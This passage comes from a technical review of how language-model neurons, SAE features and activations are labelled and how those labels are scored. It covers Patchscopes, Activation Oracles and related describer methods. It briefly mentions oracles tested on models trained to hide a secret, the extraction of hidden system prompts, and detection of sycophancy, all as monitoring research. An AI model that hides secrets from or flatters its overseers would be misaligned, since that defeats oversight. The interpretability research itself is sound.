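The main cause of failure is that most units rarely fire. Suppose a unit fires on 1,000 texts out of a million, and its label covers those 1,000 plus another 1,000 on which it never fires. The label is wrong about half the texts it covers, but its accuracy is still 99.9% because it is right about all the others. Its F1 is 0.67 and its correlation is about 0.71, both much lower because of the errors.

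Correlation passed when the researchers drew texts evenly from the whole dataset. It failed with top-and-random sampling, because its score fell for only 60% of units in the extra-labels test. So the problem with OpenAI's simulation scores was the choice of texts, not the correlation formula. Detection is open to the same objection, because with equal numbers of excerpts that do and don't activate the feature, it effectively measures balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on each group. Balanced accuracy also failed the extra-labels test, where it fell for only 54% of units.

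Rare features require large samples. If a feature fires on one text in 10,000, finding 100 texts that activate it takes a sample of about a million. Huang and colleagues avoided the need for such large samples by measuring precision and recall on separate sets of texts.

Scoring a label on new texts that a language model writes to fit it creates the opposite bias. Suppose a unit fires on every weekday but has the label "Tuesday". Texts about Tuesday will all activate it, texts about unrelated subjects won't, and the label will score 100% although it misses four-fifths of the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues found that scores based on generated inputs tend to favour labels that are too narrow. Agents that test labels by writing their own prompts therefore need to include some texts that fall outside the label but might still activate the unit.

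### The same unit on another corpus

A label can also pass every test on one collection of texts and fail on another. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues found this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), before researchers used language models to write labels. They ran about 625,000 sentences from four datasets through BERT, an early Google language model, and looked at the ten sentences in each dataset that most strongly activated a given unit.

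For unit 221, the top sentences from Quora asked about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, and those from novels were about people taking documents, business cards or walkie-talkies out of bags and pockets. Anyone who saw just one of these sets could have written a confident label. On average, the annotators found 2.5 distinct patterns per unit across the four datasets.

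Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to two properties of the vectors. Sentences from the four datasets occupy different regions of BERT's vector space, so the top ten sentences from each dataset come from different regions. BERT also gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the top ten from any one region tend to resemble each other whatever the unit represents.

They repeated the exercise with directions chosen at random. Two annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 82% of the sets of top sentences for random directions, compared with 80% for BERT's "neurons" and 14% for randomly chosen sentences. This shows that a clear pattern in the top texts is very weak evidence that a unit stands for anything. It doesn't show that MLP neurons or SAE features are meaningless, because the "neurons" tested were single coordinates of BERT's final-layer vector, and there is little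 reason to expect one coordinate to mean more than any other direction.

A 2026 study suggests that scores can change even when the corpus stays the same. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, labelled about 250 SAE features per experiment in each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They varied one part of the procedure at a time: the corpus, the random draw of example texts, the describer, and the wording of the label. They then measured how consistent each feature's score was:

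ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature)

An ICC (intraclass correlation) near 1 means that features keep their own scores when the procedure changes. Values below 0.5 count as poor.

Detection and simulation scores were stable when the labels were rephrased, with intraclass correlations (ICCs) between 0.82 and 0.93. With new example texts from the same corpus, the ICC for detection was 0.18 in one model and 0.07 in the other, and the ICC for simulation was slightly below zero in both. The ten highest-scoring features in one draw of texts overlapped with the ten highest-scoring in another about as much as two random lists would. Fuzzing scores were unreliable even when only the wording of the label changed, with an ICC of about 0.25.

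Averages over many features barely changed. In Pythia, for example, mean detection scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.69 across four corpora. The average score for a whole dictionary may therefore be fairly repeatable, even though a single feature's score is weak evidence about that feature. The ICC can also be low because the features are all labelled about equally well, so that small errors are enough to change their ranking. In either case, it makes little sense to pick the ten best features by score and study only those.

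Some differences between corpora are expected, since a feature for computer code should look different on Wikipedia. But van der Ben and colleagues found poor agreement even between the Pile and C4, two large collections of general text. The type of SAE accounted for at most 11% of the variation in any score, less than the choices in the pipeline did. If two papers use different texts to score two kinds of SAE, their scores don't show which kind is better.

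### High scores from an untrained network

Even an accurate, repeatable score might not be evidence of anything the network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced a model's weights with random numbers, which should leave no learned concepts to find. They then trained SAEs on its activations and had Llama 3.1 70B label and grade 100 features from each SAE.

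In the largest model, fuzzing scores for the random versions overlapped with those for the trained one. The gap between trained and random networks was clearer in the smallest models. As a control, the researchers fed random noise into the trained model in place of word vectors, so that a given word had a different vector each time it appeared. Scores for this control stayed near chance, which shows that the method doesn't produce high scores for everything. Detection gave similar results to fuzzing.

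The labels for the random networks were probably correct. A random network still turns the same word into the same vector each time, and an SAE can pick that vector out. The resulting feature fires on one word and its label names that word, so the grader can easily match the two. Heap and colleagues found that features in the random networks mostly fired on one token or a few. Features in the trained network fired on a wider range of tokens in later layers, as expected if they represented more abstract things. The fuzzing score did not reflect this difference.

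This is consistent with the low scores that Paulo and colleagues reported for an untrained SAE, because they used a trained language model, whereas Heap and colleagues trained the SAEs and randomised the language model. Together the results suggest that training an SAE finds regular patterns, but that these may come from the text rather than from anything the network learned. Heap and colleagues recommend comparing every set of scores with scores from a randomised network, and adding a measure of how abstract the features are. Without the randomised baseline, a reader can't tell whether an average score of 0.8 reflects anything the network learned.

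### What a label gets right about causes

Huang and colleagues also tested whether OpenAI's labels correctly describe what neurons do, by swapping activations between two runs of GPT-2 XL. Suppose some neurons have labels about years. The model reads "The year after 2023 is" with those neurons set to the values they had when it read "The year after 2000 is". If these neurons carry the year, the model should write "2001". If it still writes "2024", the information must be somewhere else.

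The researchers used tasks such as converting miles to kilometres, choosing the tense of a verb and naming capital cities. Swapping one neuron never changed the answer in the expected way, so they swapped groups of neurons whose labels named the relevant concept. On most tasks, these groups had about as much effect as randomly chosen neurons, though groups with labels about numbers did somewhat better.

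The researchers think the labels' weak results may partly be explained by models spreading information over many neurons, which would make single neurons the wrong place to look. But they also chose neurons without using labels, by measuring directly which ones fired on the relevant words and not on others, and those neurons had a much larger effect. In the first layer, the best 20% by this measure accounted for 80% of the effect of all the neurons in the layer. Better neurons therefore existed, and GPT-4's labels did not identify them.

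These results show that a correlation above 0.8 doesn't guarantee that editing a neuron will change the behaviour its label describes. The model dates from 2019 and the labels from 2023, so current labels may not fail in the same way.

### When similar models write and grade the labels

In the main experiments by Paulo and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the labels and graded them. This is only partly self-grading, because the grader's answers are checked against the target model's real activations. If the describer and the grader agree on a wrong label, the score still falls on every text where those activations contradict it.

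Scoring can miss shared mistakes when a label is vague. Huang and colleagues found the phrase "related to" in more than 30% of OpenAI's labels. One label was "mentions of pizza and related food items", which could mean all Italian food or only the ingredients of a pizza. Two copies of GPT-4 will probably interpret it the same way. The label will then score well, even though a person reading it may predict something quite different.

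The describer and the grader may also miss the same things. Language models receive text as tokens and don't see the letters. When Huang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to build their test sentences, most of its mistakes involved labels about spelling, and they had to check those with an ordinary program. A describer with this weakness is likely to miss a pattern like that of the "buff" feature. If someone supplies the correct label, a grader with the same weakness may apply it badly and score it lower than the describer's wrong one. Newer models spell much better, but the same problem would arise with any other weakness the two models share. If developers then train a new describer on the highest-scoring labels, as Choi and colleagues did, it will learn to avoid labels that the grader cannot use.

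Llama scored its own labels about the same as labels written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person, which is some evidence that it doesn't simply favour its own. The two models may still share blind spots. Feldhus and Kopf object that a high simulation score may reflect the grader's skill at spotting patterns rather than the quality of the label. They want researchers to study which concepts describers tend to favour. For example, a describer might readily produce the names of cities but miss grammatical relations between words.

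Hard negatives help with this problem, but how much they help depends on how they are chosen. A language model that doesn't account for spelling won't write test texts that differ only in spelling. Texts taken from features with similar directions are less likely to have this gap, because the choice depends on the vectors rather than on a language model's judgment of similarity.

People usually check a label by reading the texts that most strongly activate a unit and judging whether the label fits them. Oikarinen and colleagues show that this measures only recall, which did not fall for any unit in their extra-labels test. If a unit fires only on dogs, the label "animals" still fits every example people see. Bolukbasi's annotators also saw patterns in random directions about as often as in real units. These checks would be much more useful if people also judged near misses that don't activate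 the unit.

Interventions can test a label without a language model as grader. In the test with years, the result is whether the model writes "2001". Intervention scoring still relies on a language model to judge whether the new text fits the label.

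## Giving the vector itself to a language model

The methods so far give the describer only text, either excerpts that activate a unit or lists of words that the unit promotes. But a language model's layers work on vectors, so researchers can also give the model an activation directly. They run the model on a prompt such as "Please repeat the previous message", replace the vector at one position with an activation from another run, and let the model write a reply.

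Giving the model the vector itself doesn't require anyone to choose excerpts, and it works on a single activation as well as on a unit. However, the evidence is harder to inspect, because a reader can judge whether a label fits a set of excerpts but not whether it fits a few thousand numbers.

### Patching a vector into a second prompt

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, set out the general method, which needs no training.

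1. Run the target model on a source prompt and save the activation at one token and layer.
2. Start running the describer on a second prompt that contains a placeholder, such as the letter "x".
3. At a chosen layer, replace the placeholder's vector with the saved one.
4. Let the describer finish the run and continue the text.

The replacement in step 3 is

h̄(i\*, ℓ\*) ← f(h(i, ℓ))

where h(i, ℓ) is the target model's activation at token i and layer ℓ, and h̄(i\*, ℓ\*) is the describer's own vector at the placeholder. The function f converts one model's vectors into another's. When the describer is a copy of the target model, f can simply leave the vector unchanged.

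The second prompt determines what the describer writes. Given "The largest city in x", it completes a fact about whatever the vector stands for. Given a few names with short descriptions, followed by "x", it writes a description in the same format. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used the second kind of prompt to follow how Vicuna 13B, an open chat model, processes the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales". They took the vector at the last token, "Wales", from successive layers. For layers 1 and 2, the describer described a country in the United Kingdom. For layer 5, it described a title for the wife of the Prince of Wales, and for layer 6, it named Diana and gave her birth and death years.

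The second prompt doesn't mention Diana, so her identity must have come from the vector. Her dates may have come from the describer, a copy of Vicuna, which has learned them and can add them once the vector has identified her. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the layers after the patch can add information. The method guarantees only that information from the source prompt reaches the describer through the vector alone.

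Their comparison with linear probes covered 12 tasks on GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters. Patching was significantly more accurate than the probe on six tasks and significantly less accurate on one. In the task of naming a company's chief executive, patching was right 48% of the time and the probe 5%. But when the vector is patched into "the CEO of x", the describer can retrieve the answer from its own weights, so a correct answer mainly shows that the vector identifies the company. The scoring also favored patching, because an answer counted as correct if patching at any layer produced the right name within 20 tokens, whereas the probe had one guess. In addition, half the tasks had fewer than 40 examples for training the probe.

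Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, developed much the same method independently. They patched a vector over five copies of a placeholder at layer 3 of Llama 2 70B and had the model summarise the "message". They noticed that the model often kept writing after it had described the vector. If it writes "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the vector may contain only "Mount Everest". To separate the two, they scored each word t:

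relevancy = P(t | prompt, earlier words, vector) − P(t | prompt, earlier words)

A word that the describer would have written without the vector scores close to zero. This check on a description is useful and takes little compute, but it tests only whether the word depends on the vector. If the vector contains "Dallas" and the describer infers "Texas", "Texas" will also get a high score.

Chen and colleagues also tested the method on questions whose answers they knew. They generated thousands of scenes from text-based games and asked the describer to choose between two possible states of an object in the scene. It chose correctly 60% to 80% of the time, depending on the layer, compared with about 50% for guessing. A linear probe trained on 100 examples did about as well.

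### Why a model can read its own vectors

During training, the describer's later layers learned to process vectors produced by its earlier layers. If the describer is a copy of the target model, a patched activation is the same kind of vector, so the describer can often use it without further training.

It is less obvious why a vector from a late layer works when patched in at layer 3. Chen and colleagues suggest that the residual stream makes this possible, because vectors from different layers are sums that share many terms and so have roughly the same format.

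Separately trained models don't use the same coordinates, because nothing in training makes them do so. Ghandeharioun and colleagues therefore learned a function that converts vectors between models of the same family. When they patched vectors from Vicuna 7B into Vicuna 13B, the larger model generally described them better than the smaller model did. In the Pythia family, using a larger model did not improve the descriptions.

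Even with a single model, the untrained method is unreliable, partly because of the placeholder. A patch at layer 10 changes the vector from that layer onwards, but the first nine layers still represent the letter "x", and the tokens that the describer writes can attend to it there. Ghandeharioun and colleagues patched vectors from successive layers into the layers they came from. The descriptions grew more similar to Wikipedia's over the first five layers and then slowly less similar. The researchers suspect that leftover traces of "x" caused the decline.

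A bigger problem is that the model was never trained to describe a vector inserted from elsewhere. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports a test with Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The researchers averaged the model's activations over a scientific document and patched the average into a second prompt. When the prompt asked for the document's topic, the model replied that the document was empty. A prompt that just began "The following is a scientific abstract" worked better, but the generated text only weakly reflected the topic, and 100 of the 500 outputs collapsed into repetition. This is a hard test because an average over a whole document is an unusual vector, but vectors from the researchers' own method caused only one collapse with the same model and prompt.

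### Training on questions with known answers

Training the describer should help, but it requires vectors paired with correct descriptions, and no such collection exists. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) gets around this by putting known information into the target model's prompt.

Pan and colleagues have a language model write an instruction, for example to talk like a pirate, along with questions and answers about it. They save the target model's activations as it reads the instruction followed by an ordinary conversation, then train the describer to answer the questions from those activations. They compare this to teaching a model about images with questions and answers about each one.

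Some training examples contain activations from the instruction itself, and others contain only those from the user's message. The second kind is harder. When the instruction involves pirates and the user asks only for a recipe, the describer can answer correctly only if attention has carried the instruction into the vectors for the recipe question.

Nobody checks whether a particular vector contains the answer, which is the weak point of this training. If the pirate instruction has left no trace at the tokens the describer receives, the describer is still rewarded for outputting "pirate". It may therefore learn to make likely guesses, which a describer shouldn't do.

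Pan and colleagues report that their describer beat probes at uncovering hidden system prompts and extracting facts about relations, and that it improved with more data and larger models. *Doc2LoRA* reports a failed attempt to reproduce the describer from the released code and checkpoint for use as a comparison.

### Activation Oracles

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) used the same idea but trained on much more varied data. They wanted a describer that could answer any question about any activation, including questions quite unlike those it was trained on.

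An oracle's prompt gives the number of the layer that the activations came from, then one placeholder per activation, then a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the researchers change the vector h at each placeholder to

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

where v is the activation to describe and ‖·‖ is a vector's length. This rescales v to the length of h and adds it. For example, if h = (3, 4), its length is 5. Injecting v = (0, 10) adds (0, 5) and gives (3, 9). Injecting v = (0, 0.1) gives exactly the same result.

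*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that the oracle therefore receives only the activation's direction. It loses any information the target model encodes in the activation's length. In return, the same oracle can accept vectors of very different lengths, including SAE features and the difference between two models' activations on the same prompt. Karvonen and colleagues gave an oracle the differences between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning on risky financial advice. The test prompt was a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist, but the oracle's description still pointed to finance.

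Pan and colleagues replaced the placeholder's vector instead of adding to it. When Karvonen and colleagues tried this, vectors at the placeholders grew during training to 20 times their original length, or 100,000 times if the replacement came one layer later. Adding to the placeholder's vector prevented this growth.

The oracle is a copy of the target model with a small set of extra weights, called a LoRA adapter. Training changes only the adapter, so switching it off turns the oracle back into the target model. This makes it easy to produce the training activations.

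The training data consisted of about a million examples of three tasks:

- Questions about system prompts (64,000 examples), from the data that Pan and colleagues created.
- Yes-or-no questions about a text (336,000 examples), such as whether a statement is true or a sentence is in the present tense. The researchers made these from seven existing datasets.
- Context prediction (600,000 examples). The oracle receives activations from one or more neighbouring tokens and has to write the text that came just before or after them. Half the texts are web pages and half are conversations.

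Context prediction is the easiest to scale up because any text will do and nobody has to write questions. Its drawback, which became clear later, is that more than half of the training rewards the oracle for reconstructing nearby text.

Training took only about 10 hours on one H100 graphics processor for Qwen3-8B and 90 H200 hours for Llama 3.3 70B. The training activations came from a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the target model. The oracles could also answer yes-or-no questions about activations from a third and two-thirds of the way through, depths not used in training, but they did much worse on the first tenth of the layers.

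Karvonen and colleagues found that mixing the tasks helped. They compared training on system prompts alone, on system prompts and yes-or-no questions, and on all three tasks. Across 12 combinations of model and test, the full mixture did best in ten and was within the margin of error of the best in the other two. Since the full mixture also contained more examples, they ran a fairer comparison on Qwen3-8B with 400,000 examples in each condition. Three tasks still beat two on most tests, even though 60% of the examples were now context prediction, which involves no real questions. Increasing the number of examples from 400,000 to a million improved the results further.

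The mixture also made training less sensitive to the learning rate. When the researchers trained an oracle on system prompts alone, its accuracy on one test fell from 91% with the best learning rate to 65% with the second best. With all three tasks, the learning rate hardly mattered unless it was very high.

Most of the main tests used models that researchers had trained to hide a secret, and the oracles did well compared with other methods on these tests. But Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracles, which were not trained to express uncertainty, often give wrong answers without any sign of doubt.

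### Labelling features from their directions

The same technique can label an SAE feature, because a feature is also a vector. Karvonen and colleagues spent about $1,000 on some 45,000 good feature labels to add to their training mixture, but dropped the idea after mixed results. Two groups published describers specialised for SAE features in 2026.

*SAEVerbalizer* injects a feature's direction into a Gemma 3 model with a formula close to the one for oracles:

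h′ = h + α · n̄ · v/‖v‖

Here n̄ is the average length of the vectors at the injection positions, and α, normally 0.2, sets the injection strength. The describer then has to produce the feature's label. The training labels come from Neuronpedia, and a language model filters out the vague or poorly supported ones before training. Training changes only the layers after the injection.

The main measure was how often another language model judged that the describer's label agreed with Neuronpedia's, on features outside the training set. Gemma 3 27B scored 1.6% without training, 36% after 1,500 training examples and 52% after 48,000. Such a large gain from only 1,500 examples suggests that the untrained model could already make some use of the vector and mainly had to learn what to do with it. Varying the injection strength between 0.1 and 1.0 hardly affected agreement, but at 0.01 agreement fell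 to 19%.

An agreement rate of 52% is hard to interpret. The test covered only features whose Neuronpedia labels had passed the filter, so agreement is probably lower for a typical feature. But some disagreements come from errors in Neuronpedia's labels. For one feature, Neuronpedia's label is "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and the describer's is "forever". The feature's strongest activations are always on the word "forever", so the describer's label is better. The researchers chose this example, and they don't estimate how common such cases are.

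They argue that labels from example texts are superficial, and that reading the direction goes deeper. This is only half convincing, because their describer learned from labels that another model wrote from example texts. If those labels systematically leave something out, such as a feature's effect on the output, the describer has learned to leave it out too.

When they injected two directions at once, one labelled "love and enthusiasm" and the other about coffee, the describer produced "love of coffee". It can therefore pick up more than one concept from a combined vector, at least in the examples they selected. Agreement was lower for features from later layers. With 12,000 training examples, it fell from 48% at layer 16 to 25% at layer 53, possibly because a late injection leaves fewer layers to turn the vector into words.

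A larger describer did not help much with a smaller model's features. The researchers learned a linear conversion from Gemma 3 1B to the 27B model, using ordinary text and no labels. Agreement on the 1B model's features was 18.2% with the larger describer, compared with 17.6% when the 1B model described its own. For the 4B model, using the larger describer lowered agreement from 38% to 33%. The conversion probably loses some information, which is a practical reason to use a copy of the target model as the describer.

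*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also starts from Neuronpedia's labels but then trains the describer using features' real activations. The describer writes several candidate labels for a feature. Another language model writes texts to fit each candidate, and the researchers run these texts through the target model. A candidate's score is the feature's highest activation on any of its texts. The researchers then train the describer to prefer a high-scoring candidate to a lower-scoring one, and repeat the process once.

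This lets the describer improve on the labels it learned from. In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Neuronpedia's default labels scored 63% at predicting which inputs activate a feature, while SAEExplainer's labels and those GPT-5 wrote from example texts both scored 77%. On a test of the feature's effect on the output, SAEExplainer's labels scored 71% and GPT-5's scored 63%.

Like other scores based on generated texts, this reward probably favours labels that are too narrow, since one strongly activating text is enough for a high score. For example, SAEExplainer labelled one feature as references to the Dart programming language, and the label also named a particular library, file and class. A text written to fit this label activated the feature more strongly than any text on record, while a text written to fit Neuronpedia's label, which was about coding syntax, did not activate it at all. The feature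 clearly responds to Dart, but nobody wrote texts about other languages to check whether it responds to them too.

### Better oracles in 2026

In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tested Activation Oracles on Qwen3 models that were working through problems step by step. Nearly half of the oracles' answers were too vague to be wrong, such as "The model is uncertain about its calculations", which fits almost any maths problem. Specific answers were often false. For example, on a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle described the model as considering the number of eggs laid by two hens.

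Correct answers were hard to trust because an oracle may reconstruct the text near an activation and answer from that, which Jakkli and colleagues call text inversion. For example, if the text mentions modular arithmetic and the oracle reports that the model is unsure about modular arithmetic, the oracle may have recovered only the words, in which case someone could have learned as much by reading the text.

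Their cleanest test used pairs of puzzles, one complete and one missing a necessary fact. They forced the target model to write the same words for both, took activations from those words, and asked the oracle whether the model lacked information. The oracle gave the same answer in 53 of 54 cases. The activations at those words may hardly have differed, but the target model was visibly confused when working on the incomplete puzzles.

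*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., June 2026) tries to fix these problems. The team, which included Karvonen and Nanda, changed the recipe one part at a time and measured the results on AObench, a new set of 11 tests for oracles. Scores are adjusted for chance, and the original recipe scored 0.244.

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| New question-and-answer data | +0.066 |
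| Activations from five neighbouring layers | +0.05 |
| Context prediction on the target model's own writing | +0.030 |
| All of these, with a stronger injection | +0.191 |

The new questions made the biggest difference. Bauer and colleagues think the LatentQA questions were often impossible to answer from the activations, which would encourage guessing. To replace them, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a chain of thought from the target model. Claude split it in two and wrote a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from its activations. This is a sensible way to discourage text inversion, although it relies on Claude's guess about what the activations contain.

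Vectors from layer 22, about 62% of the way through the model, worked slightly better than vectors from layer 18, at the midpoint. Using layers 21 to 25 together worked better still, but it makes the oracle's input longer and slows training.

For context prediction, they replaced web pages with the target model's own chains of thought. The model's next words depend on what it was computing, whereas the rest of a web page can be predicted with little knowledge of that computation. The gain was smaller than they had hoped, and it is hard to separate from the effect of the new questions, which came from the same kind of text.

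The oracle also does better with activations from more tokens. In one test, it had to explain why the model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. It scored 1.26 out of 5 with the activation from the last token alone, and 2.10 with those from the last 50. Hallucinations fell roughly in proportion to the number of activations supplied. This makes sense if the relevant information is spread over many tokens, and it means a description of a single activation deserves less trust.

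Finally, they doubled the injection strength, which barely changed the overall score but raised the score for avoiding hallucination from 79% to 85%. They suggest that language models rarely depend so heavily on a single token and need a strong signal to do so. The oracle did much worse when they replaced the placeholder's starting vector instead, as natural language autoencoders do, but they did not test this formally.

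Bauer and colleagues call the gains in capability marginal but the gains in usability substantial. For example, the chance-adjusted score for specificity nearly tripled but only reached 0.205. The oracles still hallucinate frequently. One simple remedy is to ask the same question ten times and keep the answer only if at least eight replies agree. When the oracle had to name a secret word, single answers were right 47% of the time, while answers that passed this filter were right 94% of the time. But the filter discarded four-fifths of the cases, and it can't catch errors that the oracle makes consistently.

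Bauer and colleagues also dispute an earlier negative result from Jakkli and colleagues, who found that an oracle could hardly tell when the target model was giving in to a user's opinion (AUROC 0.55 to 0.60). Bauer and colleagues point out that Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" to everything. On a similar test, the original oracle's answers were right only half the time, but the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" separated the cases well (AUROC 0.83). This bias may not explain the earlier figures, which were already AUROCs, unless Jakkli and colleagues calculated them from the plain yes-or-no answers. Their test also involved only 20 prompts.

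Some groups now use activations from every layer, which avoids having to choose one. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) follows a recipe by Choi and colleagues that feeds each layer's activations into the corresponding layer of the oracle. Its oracle, a version of Qwen3.6-27B, was trained for 4,500 steps of 64 examples each, using less than a third as many examples as the original recipe.

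Bauer et al. also tried to train their oracle with rewards and with preferences between answers. The results were unstable, mainly because no language model could reliably tell a good answer from a bad one. Preferences worked better for He et al. because a feature's activation can be measured, whereas a free description of a single activation has no comparable number to check it against.

It also remains unclear how much the activations contribute. Early in the project, Bauer and colleagues trained a copy of the model on the same tasks but gave it the preceding text instead of the activations. It did about as well as the oracle. They ran this comparison only once and don't consider it strong evidence, but it is the right comparison. An oracle that can't beat the text-only model may still show that a particular vector contains something, but it gives no reason to prefer activations to text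 for monitoring a model. Training can even make an oracle ignore part of its input, and *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts.

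## When the answer comes from the describer's own knowledge

A describer's prior knowledge can override the information in the vector. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a language model reads "Here is a purple broccoli". When researchers patch the activation at the word "broccoli" into the question "The color of x is green or purple?", the model answers "green". The describer has read a great deal of ordinary text, in which broccoli is nearly always green.

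To measure how often the describer answers from its prior knowledge instead of the vector, researchers need cases where they know what the vector should contain and where that prior knowledge would lead to a different answer.

### Objects in unusual colours

Gong and colleagues built a dataset in which each item pairs a noun with two attributes, one that the model would predict from the noun and one that it wouldn't. For the colour questions, they took 1,146 everyday objects and found the two colours that appear most often with each in a large text collection put together to resemble Llama's training data. Other questions concern gender, culture and age. One is whether the religion of a Jewish ajahn (a Thai Buddhist teacher) is Buddhism or Judaism.

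The first prompt always states the less expected attribute, so that attribute is the right answer. The describer gets each question twice, once with the options in each order, because language models tend to favour the first option.

To measure the effect of the prior, Gong and colleagues separated biased objects from the rest. They counted an object as biased if the model, asked about it without context, chose the more common colour in both orders of the options. Llama 2 7B had 166 biased objects and Qwen3 4B had 516. Patching was less faithful on biased objects than on the rest, by 18.84% on average across four models and by 11.84% to 28.47% for individual models.

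Some of this drop may come from the vectors. The target and the describer are the same model, with the same learned associations, so the target's activation for a purple broccoli may encode the colour more weakly than its activation for a purple bag.

To find out where the bias comes from, Gong and colleagues measured how much more often each object appears in text with the first colour than with the second. When this gap was one standard deviation larger, the odds that the model was biased were 5.7 to 9.3 times higher, depending on the model. But the gap was poor at predicting which objects a model would be biased about (AUROC 0.58 to 0.62, where guessing gives 0.5). Both results can be true if a few objects have enormous gaps and most have small ones. Word frequency probably contributes to the bias but leaves most of it unexplained.

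### Subtracting the prior

Their correction compares two prompts. One is the patched question, "The color of x is green or purple?" The other contains the word itself, "The color of broccoli is green or purple?", and nothing in it suggests purple. The model's answer to the second question therefore shows its prior. For each possible next token, the method combines the two logits, which are the scores that the model turns into probabilities:

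corrected = (1 + α) × patched − α × unpatched

Here α sets the strength of the correction. With invented logits and α = 1, the calculation looks like this:

| | Green | Purple |
|---|---|---|
| Patched | 3 | 2 |
| Unpatched | 4 | 1 |
| Corrected (2 × patched − unpatched) | 2 | 3 |

With the vector patched in, "green" has the highest logit, so the describer would output "green". But compared with the unpatched prompt, the vector lowered the logit for "green" by 1 and raised the logit for "purple" by 1. The correction applies that change a second time, which puts "purple" ahead. In a longer answer, the method repeats this at every token.

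Chen and colleagues' relevancy score makes a similar comparison, but it only marks suspect words afterwards, whereas this correction changes the answer.

On the biased colour questions, the correction raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 23% to 56% and Qwen3 4B's from 48% to 73%. Llama 2 7B went from 37% to 49%, which is no better than guessing between the two options. The gains were larger when the describer had to name the colour itself, with Llama 3 8B rising from 11% to 48% and Qwen3 4B from 18% to 69%.

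Telling the describer not to use its own knowledge was much less reliable. On the gender questions, the instruction "Do not use outside or empirical knowledge" raised Llama 3 8B from 0% to 50% but cut Qwen3 4B from 35% to 2%.

The scores for the correction have a serious weakness because the right answer in every test case is the one the describer doesn't expect. A method that simply favoured the less expected answer would score well without using any information from the vector. Suppose a vector contained no information about colour, and the patched logits were 2.5 for both green and purple. The correction would change them to 1 for green and 4 for purple, and the describer would confidently report that the broccoli was purple.

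A fair test would include ordinary green broccoli and vectors that encode no colour. Gong and colleagues checked which layers favoured the stated colour when choosing where to patch, but for that check they added a question about the colour to the first prompt, so the check doesn't guarantee that the patched vectors encoded the colour.

### Questions that need only the input text

Many published tests of describers don't even require the describer to report something it doesn't expect, as the broccoli case does. Li and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B on six kinds of question from earlier papers, such as which currency a country uses or which company makes a product. They compared two describers with an ordinary copy of the same model that received the input text and the question but no activations.

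| Method | What it receives | Llama | Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained describer, using the method of Pan and colleagues | Activations from every token | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patching | One activation | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Ordinary model | The input text | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The comparison is slightly unfair to the ordinary model, because an answer counted as correct only if it appeared in the first 20 tokens, and chat models often take longer than that to give the answer. The patching scores are also unstable. When Li and colleagues ran the same patching experiment on Llama in a different order, the average rose from 0.38 to 0.49.

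The trained describer beat the ordinary Llama on two of the six tasks, both about athletes' sports and positions. It did worse on identifying which country a food comes from, a task with only 36 examples.

The activations were the describers' only source of information about the input, so these results don't show that the describers ignored them. But, as with the chief executives' names, the describer may have found only "United States" in the activations and supplied "dollar" from its own knowledge.

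Li and colleagues then tested whether the activations contain enough of the input text for this to work. They trained separate models on 8.8 million web passages to rebuild a text from its activations. With activations from every token, the models rebuilt the text almost word for word. With a single activation, they kept the general shape but lost the details. For example, "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005".

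They gave the rebuilt texts to an ordinary Llama and asked it the same six kinds of question. With texts rebuilt from all the activations, it averaged 0.64, the same as the trained describer. A version of Llama fine-tuned on Pan and colleagues' questions averaged 0.54. With texts rebuilt from single activations, the best average was 0.31, compared with 0.38 for patching, which had 32 attempts at each question.

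Text inversion is therefore enough to explain most of the published scores on these tasks, so a good score is not evidence that a describer can report what the target model has inferred. Nobody has shown that the trained describer rebuilds the text internally, and it may well do something else.

A describer that can't read the activations may still answer fluently. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to describe Llama's activations, its accuracy on currencies was zero, compared with 0.79 when Llama described its own. Given activations from a text about paella, Ministral answered that the dish came from Japan. A reader could not tell from the answer alone that Ministral had failed to read the activations. Li and colleagues acknowledge that better training might fix the problem.

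### Invented people

To separate the target's knowledge from the describer's, Li and colleagues needed facts that only the target had learned. They invented 72 people, gave each a country and five favourites (food, drink, music, sport and board game), and had language models write 500 biographies and interviews about each person. They then fine-tuned a target model on these texts. The dataset, PersonaQA, has three versions:

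- In the original version, the attributes fit the name. Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes biryani and cricket.
- In the shuffled version, people have each other's attributes. Mohammad Aziz comes from France and likes skiing.
- In the fantasy version, the names and attributes are all made up. Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and likes a sport called Zephyrball.

The target model read "My name is Mohammad Aziz", and the describer used the resulting activations to complete a phrase such as "The country of origin for x". A describer that had never learned about Aziz could guess "Pakistan" from his name, but it could get the answer "France" only from the target.

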